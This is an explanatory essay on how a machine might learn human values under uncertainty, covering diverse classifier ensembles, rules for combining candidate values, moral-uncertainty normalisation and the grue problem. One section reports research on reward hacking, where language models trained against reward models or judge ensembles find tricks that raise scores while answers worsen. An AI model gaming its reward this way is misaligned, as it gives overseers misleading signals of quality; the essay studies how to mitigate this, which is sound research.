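The two half-right candidates disagree about both examples, and each agrees with the entirely wrong one about a single example. So every pair is as diverse as the proposition requires, yet the best candidate is no better than chance. Two examples can be labelled in only four ways, so a fourth candidate would have to be correct. Four examples can be labelled in 16 ways. The labelling that gets everything wrong and the six that get exactly two right form a set of seven candidates that also satisfies the conditions. With 1,024 examples, such a set can contain 2,047 candidates, a negligible fraction of the 2^1,024 labellings.

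The proof uses a Hadamard code, a list of 2|D| strings of zeros and ones in which any two strings differ in at least half their places. Each string is one way to label the new examples. Flipping the same places in every string can turn one of them into the correct labelling without changing where any two strings differ. Every other string is then wrong about at least half the examples.

Benoit and colleagues state the result for any number of new examples, but a suitable code does not exist for every length. With three examples, the formula gives five candidates, but at most four can differ from each other in two places. The result holds whenever |D| is a power of two. The appendix gives a version for q labels, where q is prime and |D| is a power of q. There can then be q|D| − 1 candidates, each correct on at most 1/q of the examples, and any two of them agree on at most 1/q. With three labels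 and nine examples, there can be 26 diverse candidates that are no better than guessing.

The proposition shows that a bad set exists, but a real learner may never produce one. The search may therefore still succeed, but diversity alone can't guarantee it. Diversity may be enough in a very simple setting. Lee and colleagues gave DivDis 20 heads and a task where each head could only draw a straight line across a plane, and together the heads covered the whole range of lines that fitted the labels. Neural networks that recognise pictures have far more freedom.

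Benoit and colleagues tested whether more candidates would help such networks by raising the number from two to five and recording the accuracy of the best one. On the perfectly correlated version of Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% every time, so none of the added classifiers improved on the first two. DivDis scored 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4%, which is flat given the variation between runs. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, going from three candidates to five didn't help either method. DivDis became less accurate with much larger numbers of candidates, up to 64.

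Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) found something similar on a larger scale in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. They trained sets of 5 and 50 classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and made them disagree on difficult training examples. They then tested them on pictures in other styles, such as comic-book drawings. A single ordinary model was right 44.7% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the best member of the set of 5 and 45.8% for the best of the 50. Averaging the members' predictions raised accuracy more, to 48.7% for the set of 5 and 53.8% for the set of 50. The classifiers shared most of their layers, and the researchers trained only the last two, which may have limited how much the candidates could differ.

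*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer way to produce large sets of candidates. It adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and searches for settings that keep the network's accuracy but change some of its predictions. On handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs, the method found sets about as diverse as those from retraining, with less computation. It would help most if learners had too few candidates, but the results of Benoit and colleagues suggest that the problem depends more on which candidates a learner tends to find.

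### What leads a learner to the right candidate

Benoit and colleagues attribute success to the unlabelled data and the learner's bias towards some rules over others. They illustrate the role of the data with points on a square. The labelled points lie in two opposite corners, so a rule that separates left from right fits them as well as one that separates top from bottom. The correct rule is to separate left from right, but the first classifier has learned to separate top from bottom.

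If the unlabelled points all come from the other two corners, where the rules always disagree, D-BAT's second classifier finds the correct rule. DivDis optimizes for independence, so it learns a diagonal line that mixes the two features. If the unlabelled points come equally from all four corners, DivDis finds the correct rule, while D-BAT's second classifier reverses the first one and gets even the labelled points wrong.

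Accuracy also fell by up to 30 percentage points on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or a truck, as the unlabelled data moved away from the mixture that suited each method. Adjusting the strength of the disagreement penalty didn't make up for the loss. The effect was smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the shortcut was gender. D-BAT scored 84.6% with its ideal mixture and 82.8% with the one that suits DivDis. But both methods did about ten points worse when hair colour and gender were perfectly correlated in the unlabelled data too.

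The choice of network mattered about as much. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with various architectures and kinds of pretraining (earlier training on other data). The second-best network scored up to 20 points lower than the best, and no network was best on both Waterbirds and Office-Home. A high ImageNet score did not reliably predict good performance.

They then showed that the network and the unlabelled data have to be chosen together. They built a picture-sorting task with two shortcuts that both fitted all the labels. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one, and a ResNet, a common type of image network, tended to learn the other. They then applied D-BAT with the same labelled data and two different sets of unlabelled pictures. With one set, the simple network reached 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%. With the other, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet rose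 to 77.0%. Each network did well only when the shortcut it tended to learn was wrong on every unlabelled picture, because disagreeing with the shortcut then gave the right answer. The researchers designed the unlabelled sets to have this property, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how often it does.

These results help explain how the methods can work despite the enormous number of labellings. Neural networks learn some of the rules that fit more easily than others. Benoit and colleagues found that even the second, disagreeing classifier tended to be a rule that networks of its type learn easily. If those easily learned rules include the one people want, and the unlabelled examples separate it from the first rule, a list of two may be enough.

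Filan's bank balance example shows what can go wrong if they don't. Suppose the machine's unlabelled examples all describe situations after the critical block. The flipped rule fits every label and disagrees with the ordinary rule on every unlabelled example, so it is an ideal second candidate for D-BAT, and ACE would not penalise it either. DivDis would penalise it, because the flipped answers are completely predictable from the ordinary ones, but DivDis would accept a preference that reverses in every second block.

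In this example the extra candidate does little harm, because the ordinary rule is already on the list and a person could choose it with one answer. The problem is more serious when the first rule is wrong, as when a classifier has learned to tell snow from grass instead of wolves from foxes. A method that rewards disagreement could then produce a reversed rule about backgrounds as its second candidate, much as D-BAT produced a reversed rule for the points on the square, and never find a rule about animals.

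## What does averaging the candidates achieve?

A machine that has several candidates but can't tell which is right could use the sum of logarithms that Armstrong suggested on AXRP. This differs from ordinary averaging, as an example with a small budget shows.

Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, x and y. One candidate counts only x and has a weight of 0.6. Its rival counts only y and has a weight of 0.4. Three rules for combining them lead to three different divisions:

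| Rule | What the machine maximises | Units of x | Units of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6x + 0.4y | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y | 60 | 40 |
| Worst-off candidate | the smaller of x and y | 50 | 50 |

Under the weighted sum, moving a unit from y to x always gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, so the machine moves every unit. Under the logarithms, one more unit of x adds about 0.6/x and one more unit of y adds about 0.4/y. These are equal when x is 60 and y is 40, so the machine stops there. The worst-off rule depends only on the lower score, so it would divide the budget equally even if the weights were 0.999 and 0.001.

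The weighted sum hedges less than one might expect. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an online post, points out that a weight sets an exchange rate between candidates, not a share of the resources. A candidate with a weight below one half may get nothing, because some outcome may suit all the others very well. One comment gives the example of a machine evenly divided between paperclips and staples. Making only paperclips scores as well as making half of each, so the machine has no reason to make both unless it can find an object that does both jobs efficiently.

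Armstrong replied that this holds only if a candidate's value is roughly linear in resources. If the value of each good grows with the square root of the units spent on it, even the weighted sum gives about 69 units to x and 31 to y.

Much of his optimism on AXRP came from diminishing returns of this kind. He said that nobody knows the right balance between liberty and absence of pain, but that a vast range of trade-offs gives very good worlds. With square roots, an equal division achieves 71% of the maximum for each good. If the first ten units of a good achieve 90% of what all 100 would, any division that gives each good at least ten units achieves at least 90% of both. But if returns don't diminish, the logarithms give 60% of one good and 40% of the other, which may not be a good world by either standard. So his claim is mainly about liberty and pain, and only partly about how to combine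 them.

### Averages and minimums

Armstrong compared averages with minimums in an earlier online post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it.

His model has 1,005 variables, all starting at zero. People care about five known variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but the machine doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing an amount in a variable raises its value to the square root of that amount. Some of the uncertain variables are "stiff", which means that reaching any given level takes 40 times as much investment.

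A machine that maximises only the five known variables invests 200 in each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero. If it instead maximises the expected average of the 105 variables that matter, and few are stiff, the known ones reach about 8, the ordinary uncertain ones about 0.8 and the stiff ones about 0.02. This is an improvement, but it leaves the stiff variables near zero, and some of those probably matter.

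Armstrong then had the machine maximise the expected minimum of the 105 variables, to reflect the idea that losing any one would be very bad. With only a few stiff variables, it mostly gambles that people don't care about them. With 40, the chance that people care about at least one is nearly 99%, so the machine raises all 1,005 variables to roughly 0.6. Armstrong thought this much closer to what we would want. He also pointed out that the model supplies a complete list of variables, each of which is either good or irrelevant. If people might care about something, but the machine couldn't tell whether they wanted more or less of it, it would need another method.

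In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he later argued against relying on minimums, mainly because a machine may give up an unlimited amount of value for a tiny chance of raising the lowest score. The budget example shows a related problem. Suppose we add a third candidate with a weight of 0.001 that counts only z, and each unit of z costs 98 units of the budget. Under the worst-off rule, the budget now goes to one unit each of x, y and z, so x and y fall from 50 to 1. With logarithms, only about 0.1 units of the budget go to z, and x and y stay almost unchanged.

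Armstrong's alternative was to put the reasons for caution into the average. If other things might matter to people only while conscious minds exist, some candidates should multiply everything by zero when consciousness disappears. If extreme suffering might be disastrous, some should include a steeply growing penalty for it. The machine can then weigh these dangers against other gains, which it cannot do if it uses only the minimum across candidates. But somebody has to put each variable in the right category, and he acknowledged that a mistake could do serious harm. One reader defended minimums for cases with an opponent, such as someone who has placed landmines where they will do the most damage, because planning for the worst is sensible when somebody has deliberately brought it about.

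### A common unit

Another problem with the weighted sum is that multiplying all of a candidate's scores by a thousand gives it a thousand times as much influence on the sum, even though it still recommends the same actions. This problem doesn't appear in the budget example because both candidates are measured in units of goods.

Philosophers meet this problem in the theory of moral uncertainty, which asks what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is right. The most popular answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If theory i has probability pᵢ and gives option a the choiceworthiness uᵢ(a), the rule picks the option with the highest

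Σ pᵢuᵢ(a).

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* shows how an unlikely theory can dominate this sum. Suppose someone gives 99% probability to average utilitarianism, in which a world's value is its average welfare, and 1% to total utilitarianism, in which it is the total welfare. They can create one person with a welfare of 10 or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. The one person scores 10 under both theories, while the thousand people score 1 under the average theory and 1,000 under the total theory. The expected scores are 10 and 10.99, so the thousand people are chosen because of a theory with 1% probability. Armstrong adds an "exponential" utilitarianism that multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population. For ten thousand people this factor has over 3,000 digits, so the theory would determine the choice even with a probability of one in a trillion.

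One remedy is to put all theories on the same scale before averaging, and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed doing this by giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, object that this favours theories with only two levels of value. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. On the common scale, lying is as bad as moving ten billion people from happiness to agony, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if she gives the second theory only 0.000001%.

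They prefer to give every theory the same variance. The rule then picks the option with the highest

Σ pᵢ(uᵢ(a) − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the mean of theory i's scores over all options and σᵢ is their standard deviation. The aim is to give equally probable theories an equal say. A theory that scores every option the same has no say, and the standard deviation measures how far another theory is from that indifference. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, also defends this method, under the name of variance voting.

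The main objection is that the result depends on how we list the options. Suppose there are three options and two candidates. Option a scores 1 under candidate A and 0 under candidate B, option b scores 0 under A and 1 under B, and option c scores 0 under both. A has a weight of 0.55 and B has 0.45. Both candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 0.47, so dividing each weight by it gives a 1.17 and b 0.95, and a wins. Now suppose we list option a four times, perhaps because the machine can carry it out with four kinds of pen. The standard deviation of A's scores is still 0.47, but that of B's falls to 0.37. Option b now scores 1.21 and wins, although nothing important has changed.

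Irrelevant information causes similar trouble. Suppose candidate A concerns only what a machine does on Mondays and B only what it does on Tuesdays. The machine learns to notice whether a distant star looks redder or bluer than expected, with each colour equally likely. If it makes a separate Tuesday plan for each colour, good and bad plans partly average out. B's standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so its normalised scores grow by 41%. Armstrong, who had worked on normalisation with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, considered this a serious problem because it means we can't ignore irrelevant variables. Equalising the best and worst scores avoids both problems, so he thought this crude method had the best formal properties.

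Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would weight the options by a person's prior probabilities, so four copies of an option could share one weight. They would also normalise over every decision the person might face, because normalising for each decision separately can produce cyclical advice. They concede that people will rarely know where an option lies among everything they might ever do. They are looking for a standard of correct choice, not the practical procedure that a machine needs.

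Mistakes about units might cancel out if there are enough candidates. Similarly, *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that voting in a large population with certain statistical regularities can often find an option close to the best for total welfare, even if our comparisons between people are very noisy. Errors are less likely to cancel out across candidates, because candidates' errors are more strongly correlated.

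### Bargaining between candidates

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt avoid the need for a common unit by imagining that moral theories bargain with each other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the highest

Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ.

Here Π is the product over all the theories, and dᵢ is theory i's score for the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. Taking the logarithm of the product gives Σ pᵢ ln(uᵢ(a) − dᵢ), so Armstrong's sum of logarithms is Nash bargaining with a zero point chosen for each candidate.

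Multiplying all of a candidate's scores by a thousand, including its score for the disagreement point, only adds a constant to this sum, so the choice doesn't change. The scores must still measure how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. If we replaced x with its square root in the budget example, x's share would fall from 60 units to 43.

The zero point can matter even more. Suppose the y candidate's zero is at 20 units of y, so only units beyond the first 20 count as gains. With logarithms, the split is then 48 units for x and 52 for y. If the zero is instead at −100 units, the y candidate starts with a gain of 100, and x gets the whole budget.

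When people bargain, the zero is what they get if they fail to agree, but moral theories don't really negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several zeros, including each theory's worst available score, the result of doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory gets its way with probability pᵢ, but find none uniquely convincing. If the zero is the result of doing nothing, a machine can't make any change that lowers even one candidate's score, however small that candidate's weight, so a long list of candidates could leave it unable to do anything.

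Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection to the rule is how it treats risk. In the budget example, a lottery with a 60% chance of spending everything on x and a 40% chance of spending everything on y gives the candidates expected scores of 60 and 40. Dividing the budget 60/40 gives the same scores, so the rule is indifferent between the two. They doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. This indifference is awkward for Armstrong's proposal too, because the lottery is certain to leave one candidate with nothing. A machine could rule out the lottery by taking the logarithm of the scores in each possible outcome before averaging over the chances, but it would then be imposing its own attitude to risk on every candidate.

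The rule can also give different answers when we combine decisions. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to donate to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. She gives equal probability to a utilitarian theory, which cares mostly about the donation, and a common-sense theory, which cares mostly about the killing. Their scores for the four combinations are:

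| Combination | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny uses bargaining and treats her choices as a single decision, she lets the two die and donates to preventing extinction, which scores 9 under both theories. If she bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and both expected scores are zero. A machine that handled one request at a time could therefore miss good compromises, and it could never treat everything it will do as one decision.

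Bargaining does have an advantage when an improbable candidate implies enormous stakes. With a weighted sum, a candidate with 1% of the weight gets the whole budget if a unit spent on its good scores over 99 times as much as a unit spent on its rival's. With a weighted sum of logarithms, and each score's zero set at no spending, it gets one unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining more resistant to domination by improbable theories, though not immune, because with some disagreement points the improbable theory still determines the outcome. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness, but in the published version (2024) they call it an open question which approach is better.

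Another approach divides the resources rather than the scores. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives each theory a share of someone's resources in proportion to its probability, then lets the theories trade. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar proposal, under which a donor might give 60% of her earnings to global health charities. This is the same 60/40 split that the logarithms without a zero point give. Dividing resources works well for money, but it is less clear how to divide a decision about whether to allow a new technology.

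### Values that oppose each other

The candidates in the budget example compete only for resources. Armstrong gave human flourishing and paperclips as an example of values that are easy to combine for this reason. If the budget doubles, the logarithms give 120 units to one candidate and 80 to the other, so both get more.

Antagonistic values score the same thing in opposite ways. Armstrong mentioned a value that treats extreme suffering as good, and Filan's two bank-balance candidates become antagonistic after the critical block. Suppose the balance ranges from 0 to 100. The ordinary candidate's score is the balance and the flipped candidate's score is 100 minus the balance, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms gives a balance of 60, which gives the ordinary candidate 60% of its maximum score and the flipped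 candidate 40%.

Diminishing returns don't help if one candidate is the exact negative of the other. If the ordinary candidate's score grows with the square root of the balance, a balance of 50 gives the ordinary candidate 71% of its range but the flipped candidate only 29%. The two percentages add up to 100 at every balance.

Conservative rules can do worse than plain averaging when one candidate value favours suffering. For example, that candidate might have a weight of 0.01 and its exact opposite a weight of 0.99. If both use the same unit, maximising the weighted sum produces no suffering. Maximising the weighted sum of logarithms, with each candidate's zero at its worst outcome, produces 1% of the maximum suffering, and the worst-off rule produces half. Guaranteeing every candidate some influence on the outcome makes sense only if every candidate should have some, so we would have to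 exclude candidates like this one before combining the rest.

### A thousand versions of one candidate

If a machine has no basis for choosing weights, it might count every candidate equally. This can go badly wrong when irrelevant features multiply the candidates.

In Armstrong's example of the "happy" pictures, one candidate concerns the faces and its rival concerns the word. Suppose the machine then learns ten yes-or-no features of faces that make no difference to anyone, and each doubles the number of ways to write the face candidate. There are now 1,024 versions of the face candidate, all with the same recommendations, and still one version of its rival. The rival's share of the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/1,025, even though the machine has learned nothing more about what people want. Under the logarithms, the rival's share of the budget falls from 50 units to about 0.1. With twenty such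 features, its share of the weight would be less than one in a million.

One solution is to group the candidates before weighting them. If all 1,024 versions recommend the same actions in every situation the machine might meet, they can share a weight of 1/2. Nash bargaining then treats them exactly like a single candidate, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The weighted sum does too if the versions use the same scale. A rule that follows the most probable candidate fails even with shared weights, because splitting a 60% candidate into two 30% versions makes it lose to a 40% rival. The worst-off rule needs no grouping, since a copy has the same score as the original.

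Exact copies are easy to merge, but two versions might differ in one rare situation. A machine that merged them because they nearly always agree could lose an important distinction, such as whether a patient has consented. If it never merged such versions, it would again be counting each one separately.

Weights based on simplicity reduce the problem without any grouping. Suppose that mentioning an irrelevant feature takes two bits plus the bits needed to identify it among the ten. Each mention divides a candidate's weight by 40. The combined weight of all 1,024 versions is (1 + 1/40)^10, or about 1.28 times the weight of the plain version, so the rival keeps about 44% of the total weight. With n features the factor is (1 + 1/(4n))^n, which stays below 1.29 for any n. For this purpose, the number of candidates is manageable if the weights fall fast enough as descriptions get longer.

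### Tests with learned reward models

AI developers already average candidates when training language models. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. If this training continues for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. Combining several reward models into an ensemble might prevent this.

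In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They combined the ensemble's scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model.

In one test they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. They saw no overoptimisation with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but using the mean led to overoptimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In another test they trained the language model by reinforcement learning. The two conservative methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. The lowest score probably worked well here because the reward models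 were all attempts at the same thing, and none was like the third candidate in the budget example, under which one unit of z would justify sacrificing nearly everything else.

Later work made ensembles need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three separate reward models with one network that has three output layers, and finds similar gold scores. But output layers that share most of a network may also share its errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions inside the network resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate output layers.

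In the subtitle of their 2023 study, Eisenstein and colleagues wrote that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the study found that an ensemble still makes the errors its reward models share. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before learning to predict rewards.

The same problem appears in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained a model on school mathematics problems using other models' judgements of its answers. With several judges, the reward rose more smoothly than with one. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The model seemed to have found tricks that worked on all the judges.

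A calculation shows why adding more reward models to the average stops helping. Suppose each model's error has one part unique to that model, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one part shared by all of them, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Suppose also that a machine picks the highest-scoring of a million equally good plans.

| Reward models in the average | Standard deviation of the error | Average error of the chosen plan |
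|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 0.71 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 0.51 | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 2.4 points |

Averaging four reward models removes over a third of the exaggeration, but averaging even an unlimited number leaves 2.4 points. Penalising disagreement between the models can't remove those points, because the error behind them raises every model's score equally. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast averaging helps when the reward models come from a single distribution, such as repeated runs of one training process. But as more models are added, their average approaches the mean of that distribution, which still contains any mistake the training process makes on average.

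It is also hard to tell from pairs of judges how often they will all fail together. Suppose three judges each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently of each other, so every pair fails together one time in four. If the three are also independent as a group, they all fail together one time in eight. But if the number of failures is always odd, they all fail together one time in four, and if it is always even, they never do.

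One model that doesn't share the others' error can make a large difference, depending on how the scores are combined. If four reward models overrate a bad answer by 3 points and a fifth scores it correctly, the mean is still 2.4 points too high, but the lowest score is correct. However, if the fifth model gave absurdly low scores to good answers, using the lowest score would make the machine reject them.

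## Do the bizarre candidates cancel out?

On AXRP, Armstrong suggested that averaging would get rid of most candidates like Filan's flipped bank balance. For each candidate on which someone starts to want the opposite after a certain block, there is another on which they start to want the same thing twice as strongly, and he saw no reason to prefer one to the other. He waved his arm while holding a mug and said that the movement might cause a disastrous tsunami in three years or prevent one. People ignore both possibilities because they have no reason to think either is more likely.

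Filan asked why the average would not then be zero. Suppose a machine is unsure whether Filan will value human happiness tomorrow as he does today (X) or in the opposite way (−X). The average of X and −X is zero, so the machine would treat him as neutral about happiness.

### What the average comes to

Let X be the ordinary candidate's score for some outcome after the block. The reversed candidate's score is −X and the doubled candidate's is 2X. If each of these two has a weight of q and the ordinary candidate has the rest, the average is

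(1 − 2q)X − qX + 2qX = (1 − q)X.

When q is 1%, the average is 99% of X. The doubled candidate offsets only half of the reversal, because reversing X lowers the score by 2X and doubling it raises the score by only X. Replacing 2X with 3X would offset the reversal fully and make the average exactly X. If the only candidates are X and −X, weighted equally, the average is zero, as Filan feared.

A machine can't work out which candidate belongs in the middle by pairing them. X is midway between −X and 3X, but −X is midway between X and −3X, so a machine that started from the reversed candidate could cancel the ordinary one in the same way. Armstrong's answer works if X already has most of the weight, but then it hardly matters whether the other candidates cancel out.

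The mug is a better analogy for a different kind of bizarre candidate. One candidate might add a point to the ordinary score for every new block, and another might subtract a point. Their descriptions are equally long, so a simplicity prior gives them about the same weight, and their average leaves the value of money unchanged. A reversal changes how the money itself counts, and no equally simple candidate offsets it. The candidate that averages with −X to give X is 3X, which takes longer to describe because it needs a number instead of just a minus sign.

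The cancellation mostly fails with logarithms, although Armstrong thought it would work. As in Nash bargaining, doubling a candidate's scores doesn't change its influence, so the doubled candidate offsets no more than the original would. Logarithms also keep the candidates that add points for blocks from fully cancelling those that subtract them. Suppose the balance is worth 100 points, and a longer blockchain adds 60 under one candidate and removes 60 under the other. The plain average is still 100, but the average logarithm is that of a score of 80, because 160 × 40 = 80². A machine that summed logarithms would therefore give up some money to keep the blockchain from growing, though only about half a point if each of the two candidates had a weight of 1%.

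### Reversals in many features

Neither Filan nor Armstrong worked out what happens when many features can each reverse a value, but the calculation is short. Suppose feature i reverses the value with probability qᵢ, independently of the others, and a second reversal restores it. On average, the feature multiplies X by (1 − qᵢ) − qᵢ, or 1 − 2qᵢ. Because the features are independent, these averages multiply, and the average for n features is

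X(1 − 2q₁)(1 − 2q₂) … (1 − 2qₙ).

If 100 features each have a 1% chance of reversing the value, the expected value is 0.98^100 times X, or about 13% of X. The number of reversals has a 57% chance of being even and a 43% chance of being odd. With 1,000 features, the expected value falls to about two billionths of X. The table shows how much the result depends on whether later features are less likely to reverse the value.

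| Chance that feature i reverses the value | Left after 10 features | After 100 | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every feature | 82% | 13% | almost nothing |
| 1% divided by i | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| 1% divided by 2^i | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the last row, the chances never add up to more than 1%. The product can't be smaller than 1 minus twice their sum, so the average is at least 98% of X however many features the machine discovers. In general, if every qᵢ is below one half, the average stays above some fixed positive share of X exactly when the sum of all the qᵢ is finite. In the middle row the sum is infinite, but it grows so slowly that the average would fall to half of X only after roughly 600 trillion features.

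All three rows have the same number of candidates, since n features allow 2^n patterns of reversal. They differ only in the weights. A simplicity prior passes the test because all the reversals share a fixed amount of weight. With the ten-bit instruction from the earlier example, the qᵢ add up to less than a thousandth and at least 99.8% of X survives. A machine that gave every newly discovered feature the same 1% chance of reversal would fail the test.

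### When a smaller average changes decisions

Losing 87% of X doesn't matter if every score shrinks by the same factor, because multiplying all scores by one positive number preserves the order of the options, including gambles. This makes the blockchain nearly harmless, since it grows by the same amount whatever a machine does with Filan's money.

Shrinking some values more than others distorts decisions. Suppose each of 100 features has a 1% chance of reversing the value of money, and none can reverse the value of friendship. A job that gains 10 points of money and loses 2 points of friendship is worth taking, but the machine counts the money as 1.3 points and rejects the job.

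The values of unfamiliar situations may also shrink more than those of familiar ones, because more features have new settings there. A plan worth 50 points that changes 100 features counts as 6.6, so the machine chooses a familiar plan worth 10. The same factor shrinks losses, so the machine is not simply being cautious. It would count a disaster of −50 in the unfamiliar situation as only −6.6 and accept it to avoid a familiar loss of 10.

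Filan's comparison of tomorrow with today raises the same problem. Bitcoin adds about 52,600 blocks a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of reversing what people value, a year of blocks would shrink every value by about 10%. The machine would give 10% less weight to happiness next year than to happiness now, only because of how it treats blocks.

### Green and grue

A machine therefore needs some reason to give reversals little weight. Armstrong said the question was exactly analogous to the problem of induction, which is how to justify expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Filan replied that induction can rely on a prior and suggested that extrapolation might be using a prior over concepts.

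Armstrong had already dismissed the flipped candidates as "grue and bleen" examples, after two words that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald not examined before the date.

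Goodman pointed out that whether the definition of "grue" or "green" mentions a date depends on which words you start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. To someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, "green" would seem contrived, because they would have to define it as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

We can do the same with bank balances. Call a balance "hilo" if it is high before block two million or low from then on, and "lohi" if it is low before block two million or high from then on. In English, the flipped candidate has an exception, because the person wants a high balance until block two million and a low one afterwards. In the new language, the flipped candidate says that the person always wants a hilo balance, and the ordinary candidate has the exception, because the person wants a hilo balance until block two million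 and a lohi one afterwards.

A simplicity prior depends on the language used to describe the rules. The lengths of a rule's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the languages. This difference matters little for very long rules. But if the translator takes 50 bits, a rule's weight can differ between the languages by a factor of about 10^15, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two short rules.

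However, no language can make every flip simple. The weights of all the candidates add up to at most one, so at most a hundred of them can have a weight of 1% or more. A badly chosen language might favour some bizarre candidates, but it couldn't give substantial weight to every candidate on an endless list. This is a fairly strong reply to the combinatorial worry, but a weak explanation of why a particular flip is wrong. Armstrong didn't want to rely too much on complexity, and remarked that even a preference that depends on the length of the blockchain is a relatively simple function.

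Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have made many predictions using "green" and hardly any using "grue", so "green" is better entrenched and is the word to use in the next prediction. A machine could apply this rule by preferring candidates stated in concepts that people use. The rule looks circular as a defence of induction, because it relies on past practice to decide what to expect next. Goodman accepted this sort of circularity. He thought people justify rules of inference by the particular inferences they accept, and particular inferences by the rules.

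The circularity seems less troubling for values than for emeralds, because people's concepts are evidence of what they care about, whereas an emerald's colour doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. If nobody has ever thought about hilo balances, that is some reason to doubt that anybody wants one.

### Other values and meta-preferences

Armstrong gave two further sources for the prior. One is that none of the many known pieces of human values suddenly reverses, so it would be surprising if only this one did. Goodman called such a generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis. If every bag you have opened held marbles of a single colour, you can infer the colour of all the marbles in a new bag from just one of them. Similarly, a machine that has learned a thousand stable values can infer that the next one is probably stable.

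Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how far we can extrapolate from such a record. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of a reversal, and that all chances from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. After n trials without a reversal, the chance of one in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The Bitcoin blockchain has over 900,000 blocks, so the chance of a reversal at the next block is less than one in 900,000. But by the same rule, there is about an even chance of at least one reversal before the blockchain doubles in length. The record of a single value therefore supports only a fairly short extrapolation. Armstrong's appeal to all the other values makes n much larger, if they count as separate trials.

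This argument assumes what Goodman questioned, since every flip scheduled for a future block also fits the past record. A machine needs that assumption to predict anything, so it isn't a special weakness of value learning. The argument also assumes that the machine can already tell what people's values have been, but the same record of behaviour fits Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, in which people want the opposite of what they seem to want and are wrong about everything.

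Some preferences do reverse at a set moment. At five in the morning on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. A machine that ruled out all such reversals would have kept driving on the left, into oncoming traffic. But the example mostly supports Armstrong. Sweden's parliament had approved the change four years earlier, which provided plenty of the advance evidence he asked for, and the drivers' underlying wish to avoid collisions never changed. His generalisation is more plausible for what people ultimately want than for the means they use.

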